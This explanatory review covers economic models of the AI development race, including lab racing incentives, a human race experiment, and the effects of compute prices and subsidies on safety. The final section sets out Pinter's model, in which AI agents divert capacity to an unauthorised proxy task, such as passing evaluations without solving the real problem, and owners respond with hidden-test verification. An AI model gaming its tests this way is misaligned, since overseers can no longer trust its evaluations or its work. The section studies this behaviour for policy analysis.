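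A lab that slows down and arrives a month later loses 0.25 per cent of its expected value by waiting and another 2.5 per cent through worse odds of winning the prize, or 2.75 per cent in all. Its delay reduces only the danger from its own system, which is a third of the industry's total. The lab therefore accepts the delay only if the same delay by all three labs would cut the industry's accumulated hazard by at least three times 2.75 per cent, or about 0.083. (On this scale, a hazard of 1.39 corresponds to a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe.) If one rule slowed every lab equally, their odds of winning would not change and each would benefit from the whole reduction in danger, so a cut of 0.0025 would be enough.

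| What determines the pace | Computing power spent on capability | Length of race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| The prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Making the prize independent of speed removes 63 of the 69 percentage points of risk that separate racing from the common rule. If each lab first has to count all the danger it adds, the risk falls to 33 per cent, and changing the prize then removes only the remaining 27 points. The order matters because the two effects multiply. A lab that counts a third of the danger acts as though every private gain from speed, including the better odds of winning, were three times as large. Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for 65 per cent of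 the gap. This share falls to 44 per cent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75.

These figures illustrate the model and don't measure real labs. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability, and acknowledges that this assumption largely determines how much of the pressure on each lab comes from the prize. The common rule cuts research almost to nothing partly because the labs' payoffs include no revenue from customers during the contest. If the delay is limited to 12 months, the best common rule allows 7.7 per cent and leaves a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

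In the model, a principal also has little reason to slow down alone. If one lab adopts the common rule's pace, its rivals cut their capability research only from 50 to 35 per cent of computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, a drop only 27 per cent as large as when every lab follows the rule. Extra safety work also has a limited effect while the race continues. When every lab has to raise its safety work from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, the labs increase their capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, and the risk falls only to 54 per cent. Gan expects that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026, will not slow the race because each company can still set its own pace.

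If labs published every capability finding immediately, both forces would disappear. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance all three systems, so each lab would weigh the full danger. In practice, labs publish late and keep some work private. Foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, could also use the published findings.

### How people behave in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited participants online, paired them as rival companies in a simpler race, and analysed the decisions of 338 of them. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more immediately. A player who chose Unsafe against a Safe rival earned 2.4 units, and the rival earned 0.6. If both chose Unsafe, each earned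 2, and if both chose Safe, each earned 1. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one.

The player with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The table below shows the expected earnings under these rules and, in the last column, the average share of Unsafe choices from the second round on.

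| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 units | 61 units | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 units | 27 units | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 units | 7 units | 56.4% |

As the maximum risk rose from 10 to 90 per cent, the payoff from a wholly Unsafe race fell by almost nine-tenths, but the share of Unsafe choices fell by only about eight percentage points. This is partly because a tiny lead wins the whole prize, so players have a strong reason to take some risk even when constant risk-taking carries a large penalty. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always chooses Safe. Under the 90 per cent maximum, a player who chooses Unsafe once faces a 10 per cent risk of a setback but wins the whole prize instead of half, which raises expected earnings from 59 to 99 units.

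Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare the 60 and 90 per cent groups, and found no difference. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, did not predict how often they chose Unsafe. Players in the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe significantly more often than those in either of the other groups.

The other findings come from analyses the researchers had not planned. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had just done so. The effect in the paper's title has weaker support. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, but this result was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much competition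 increases risk-taking. It also tests only the incentive to win the prize, because a setback never harmed the other player.

### When more expensive computing power makes systems safer

A government or cloud provider that can't set the pace of a race may still be able to change the price of computing power. Jensen and colleagues study this lever with a model that extends the earlier choice between safety and performance to several firms. Each firm buys computing power at a price r and divides it between performance (X_p) and safety (X_s). The results are

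p = B × X_p^β and

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ).

A and B measure how productive the spending is, while α and β measure how quickly results grow as spending rises. If β is 0.5, a firm needs four times the computing power to double its performance. The last parameter, θ (theta), measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. It can be negative, which would mean that higher-performing systems are easier to make safe.

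As in the one-firm version, s is the odds of a good outcome, so a firm avoids causing a disaster with probability s/(1 + s). Let σ (sigma) be the chance that every firm avoids one. Firm i's expected profit is

σ × p_i/(p_1 + … + p_n) − (1 − σ) × d_i − r × (X_s + X_p).

The fraction is the firm's chance of winning a prize worth 1, and d_i is its loss if a disaster happens. The first two terms are the expected benefit in the decision rule, and the last is the cost c. A firm's safety raises σ for every firm, and its performance lowers every rival's chance of winning.

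Substituting the first production formula into the second gives

s = (A/B^θ) × X_s^α × X_p^(−θβ).

If a firm multiplies both inputs by the same factor k, its safety s changes by a factor of k^(α − θβ). With α = β = 0.5, halving both inputs multiplies s by 0.84 when θ is 0.5 and by 1.19 when θ is 1.5. In the second case the firm does less safety work, but the weaker system is so much easier to make safe that safety improves.

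To see why a higher price leads firms to cut both inputs, take two identical firms that lose only the prize in a disaster (d = 0). Each firm buys each input until a little more would bring in exactly what it costs, which gives

r × X_s = ασ/(2(1 + s)) and

r × X_p = βσ × (1/4 − θ/(2(1 + s))).

The right-hand sides don't contain r, so at any given level of safety, doubling the price halves both purchases, which multiplies s by 2^(θβ − α). That factor is above 1 only if θ > α/β, the condition in the paper's first claim. The paper's introduction reverses the condition, but its formal claim and scaling equation agree with this result.

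The table shows what happens when the price doubles, with α = β = 0.5 and A set so that each firm starts with odds of 9 to 1.

| θ | Each firm's odds of avoiding a disaster | Chance that neither causes one | Change in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 → 8.0 | 81% → 79% | −31% |
| 1 | 9 → 9 | 81% → 81% | −29% |
| 1.5 | 9 → 9.9 | 81% → 83% | −27% |

The odds change less than the factors of 0.84 and 1.19 imply because firms also adjust how they divide their computing power. They put a larger share into safety when safety starts to fall and a smaller share when it starts to rise.

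Performance has no value of its own in this model, because the firms compete for a fixed prize, but the public would probably mind losing it. Suppose the public values performance in proportion to p and enjoys it only if there is no disaster. In the last row, doubling the price is then worthwhile for the public only if the harm from a disaster is at least 14 times the value of the original level of performance. In the first row, doubling the price both lowers performance and makes a disaster more likely.

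By the same rule, cheaper computing power makes the race more dangerous if θ > α/β, even if no firm becomes more reckless. Better methods for raising performance also make it more dangerous whenever θ is positive, because a higher B lowers s. If θ is zero, such methods leave safety unchanged, because both firms improve equally and neither gains an advantage it could trade for more safety.

Nobody has measured these parameters well enough for a regulator to know which row applies. Jensen and colleagues cite experiments in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as they grew, but those rates don't measure how much harder a more capable system is to make safe. A regulator who taxes computing power without knowing θ could make the race safer or more dangerous.

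### Subsidising one firm

A supplier could also charge firms different prices. Jensen and colleagues find that if disasters are costly to the firms, a large enough subsidy to any one of them makes the chance of disaster as small as the supplier likes. The other firms can no longer compete, so the subsidised firm spends its cheap computing power on safety instead of performance. A smaller subsidy can raise the chance of disaster, because it makes the firm more competitive while its rivals are still competing. The result also depends on the prize being fixed, since a firm that values performance for its own sake may keep pursuing it after its rivals have given up. A supplier that creates a near-monopoly may also harm customers in other ways.

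If the supplier can afford only a moderate subsidy, it has to decide which firm should get it. Suppose one firm is better at turning computing power into performance and any firm can cause a disaster. When θ is low, subsidising the weaker firm is safer, because a wider gap would make that firm cut corners. When θ is higher, subsidising the stronger firm is safer, because its lead reduces the pressure on it to cut corners. When θ is very high, a moderate subsidy to either firm lowers safety, so the supplier should give none.

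*Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, the fifth part of the blog series, usually recommends charging more to the firm that cares more about safety, whereas Jensen and colleagues, in their paper's fourth claim, recommend subsidising that firm if it is much more safety-conscious than its rival. The term "safety-conscious" has a different meaning in each.

In the blog post, a safety-conscious firm has a higher d, meaning it would lose more in a disaster. When computing power becomes more expensive, such a firm protects its safety spending, while a firm with less to lose cuts safety more. The post concludes that if one firm has to pay more, it should usually be the one that would cut safety less. Subsidizing the less careful firm can also help by giving it a lead, which reduces its need to cut safety.

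In the fourth claim, the safety-conscious firm believes safety is hard to achieve, so it assumes a lower A. Its rival believes that a little spending will make its system safe. If the rival is overconfident enough, it will use cheap computing power to improve performance whatever the danger, so the supplier should help the safety-conscious firm win. The claim holds only if the winner is the only firm that can cause a disaster and the two firms' beliefs differ greatly. If their beliefs differ less, subsidising the overconfident firm can be safer.

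The results in the paper and the post largely agree once both use the same definition. In an appendix, Jensen and colleagues let the firms differ in d and find that subsidising the firm with less to lose is often safer. Both sets of results have exceptions. In the post, for example, the careful firm should pay less at middling values of θ if it is also better at producing performance. The post's author is unsure what drives the main result, but suspects that it depends on the assumption that any firm can cause a disaster. The post also misstates the condition for one example as α < θβ. In that example α, β and θ are all 0.5, so α is greater than θβ, which is 0.25, and this is why higher prices lower safety there.

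A supplier that sees a firm spending heavily on safety can't tell from the spending alone whether the firm fears a disaster or thinks safety is hard. The supplier would need to know the reason, because the best price can be high in one case and low in the other.

### When subsidies help customers

Governments usually subsidise computing power for other reasons. Beijing, for example, has committed 100 million yuan a year to firms that work on large AI models. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025) ask in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* when such subsidies leave customers better off. In their model, one provider owns a general-purpose model and two competing firms pay to adapt it with their own data, as two makers of AI legal assistants might. The provider first sets its prices for adapting the model and for answering requests. The firms then decide how much data to use, which determines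 the quality of their products, and finally set prices for their customers. Computing and data preparation costs both rise with the square of the amount of data.

Subsidies for computing power increase consumer surplus, the value customers get beyond what they pay, only when the costs of computing power or data preparation are already low. Policies that sharpen price competition, such as rules that make prices easier to compare, help customers only when those costs are high. When prices fall, a firm earns less from each customer, so it has less reason to improve quality and buys less adaptation. Policies that sharpen competition over quality, such as action against exaggerated claims about AI products, help customers at any level of cost.

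As chips get cheaper, a subsidy that does little for customers today may start to help them, while measures to lower prices may stop helping. Either policy can sometimes raise everyone's profits as well as consumer surplus. Stronger competition over quality helps customers most reliably and also benefits the provider, but the two firms are likely to oppose it because it reduces their profits.

Qian and colleagues' model does not include disasters. A subsidy that gives customers better products could also make the race more dangerous if θ is above α/β, so a government would have to weigh the better products against the added danger.

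### Whether markets restrain the AI systems themselves

So far, each firm has decided how to use its computing power. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, the economist Gabor Pinter instead supposes that AI agents decide. Each agent weighs its firm's profit from useful work against a proxy score from an unauthorised task, such as passing evaluations without solving the underlying problem. It diverts capacity to that task until

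m × (profit from one more unit of useful capacity) = ψ/(b₀ + b),

where b is the capacity it has diverted, ψ (psi) is the weight it puts on the score, and b₀ sets how quickly the score's appeal fades. The remaining term, m, is the share of profit that the firm can expect to keep after any disaster.

Market prices discourage diversion. When agents throughout the economy divert more, firms have less useful AI for their employees to work with, so they want fewer employees and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI more profitable, which gives agents a stronger reason to do useful work. With Pinter's illustrative figures, halving useful capacity raises the profit from one more unit of it by 59 per cent if wages stay the same and by 74 per cent once they fall.

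Shared risk counteracts this. As agents divert more capacity in total, a disaster that destroys part of everyone's output becomes more likely. The disaster would reduce profits but not the proxy score, so a higher risk lowers m and makes useful work less attractive. In one numerical example, where a disaster destroys 99 per cent of output, the same economy can settle with agents diverting either about 3 or about 87 per cent of capacity. Agents divert little if they expect little diversion, because useful work is then profitable, but if they expect a disaster they pursue the proxy score instead, which makes the disaster more likely.

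Pinter also asked four language models for plausible values. Their central guesses imply that agents divert between 1 and 7 per cent of capacity and that shared risk adds very little. These results offer little reassurance because the guesses already assumed low diversion.

In the main version of the model, owners know the agent's objective but can't change it, so they choose only how much capacity to install. With a single industry and some diversion, they generally install too much. When all firms expand together, wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable, so agents divert more. The extra diversion raises the risk of disaster, which encourages still more diversion and increases everyone's expected losses. An owner deciding alone ignores these effects. In Pinter's example, firms install 1 unit of capacity when 0.86 would be best for people.

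A tax on AI capacity could correct this, but its effect depends on which industry is taxed. Suppose software and consumer devices are both needed for a final product, and software agents divert much more capacity than device agents. More AI in the device industry makes software relatively scarce and raises its price, so software agents do more useful work. In a numerical example of this kind, a small tax improves welfare if it applies only to the industry whose agents divert more, but reduces welfare if it applies only to the other industry. Taxing both industries still helps, but less than taxing only the one with more diversion. The case for more investment in the industry with less diversion disappears if customers can easily substitute one good for the other.

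In an extension, owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make the proxy score harder to earn. Verification lowers ψ and is the closest the model comes to letting a principal improve the objective. If all firms verify more, agents do more useful work, but wages also rise, which offsets part of the gain in profit. Without shared risk, firms would buy slightly too much verification, because each expects a return at current wages that it won't get once the others verify more. With shared risk, extra verification also makes disasters less likely, and whether it helps overall depends on which effect is larger.

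Moving some spending from capacity to verification has a clearer benefit. Firms use less AI but control it better, so useful output stays about the same while diversion and the risk of disaster fall. A firm that did this alone would bear the whole cost but share the reduction in risk with everyone else, so the improvement depends on firms making the change together.
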